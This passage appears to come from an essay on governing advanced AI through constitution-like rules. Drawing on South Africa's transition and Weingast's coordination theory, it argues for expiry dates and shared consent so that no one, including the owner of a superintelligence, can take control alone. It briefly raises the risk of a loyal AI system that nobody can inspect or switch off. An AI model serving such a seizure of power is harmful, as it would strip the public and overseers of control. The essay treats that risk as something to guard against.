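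The 1808 date also suggests a remedy, because an expiry date limits the harm a bad rule can do. South Africa's principles also stopped applying once the court had certified the constitution, and later parliaments could amend the text by the procedures it contained. Rules for the transition could likewise settle who may change the AI's instructions and how a later body will take over, and leave questions about the good society to that body. A perfectly flexible rule would bind nobody, but drafters can make a rule hard for the people it restrains to change on their own while making it much easier for everyone to change together.

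The drafters would have no mandate from the world, because a few governments and companies would be writing rules for eight billion people. The parties at South Africa's talks had a similar problem, since they negotiated before most of the population had ever voted in a national election. They settled little themselves and left the rest to an elected assembly, though critics still argue that the settlement protected wealth that white South Africans had gained under apartheid. An elected world assembly is unlikely to appear in time, so the second stage of writing rules for AI might have to rely on national parliaments and on panels of citizens chosen by lot.

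A rule that limits a future ruler also needs less authority than a rule that creates one. The drafters don't need a vote to propose that nobody be able to take control without the consent of others. The developer's directors have little basis for objecting that the drafters were unelected, since the directors were not elected by the public either. People in Kenya or Brazil can make that objection, and the drafters should give them some of the power to grant or refuse consent, as well as a share of the profits.

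The last objection is that the owner of a superintelligence could ignore all of this. That would be true if the owner already had a loyal system that nobody else could inspect or switch off. But at first the directors would still depend on other people, who would have to decide when to resist.

The political scientist Barry Weingast argued in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997) that a constitution helps people decide when to resist a ruler. Many people may be willing to resist if enough others will join them, but they disagree about which act goes too far. If the constitution sets a clear limit, they all know when to act. When Yahya Jammeh refused to accept his election defeat in Gambia, neighbouring countries did not have to debate whether he was still a tolerable president, because everyone knew he had lost.

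A published expiry date could work the same way for an AI project if it fell while the developer still needed other people. With six-month terms, employees and governments would have a first date to watch in the first year instead of the fifth.
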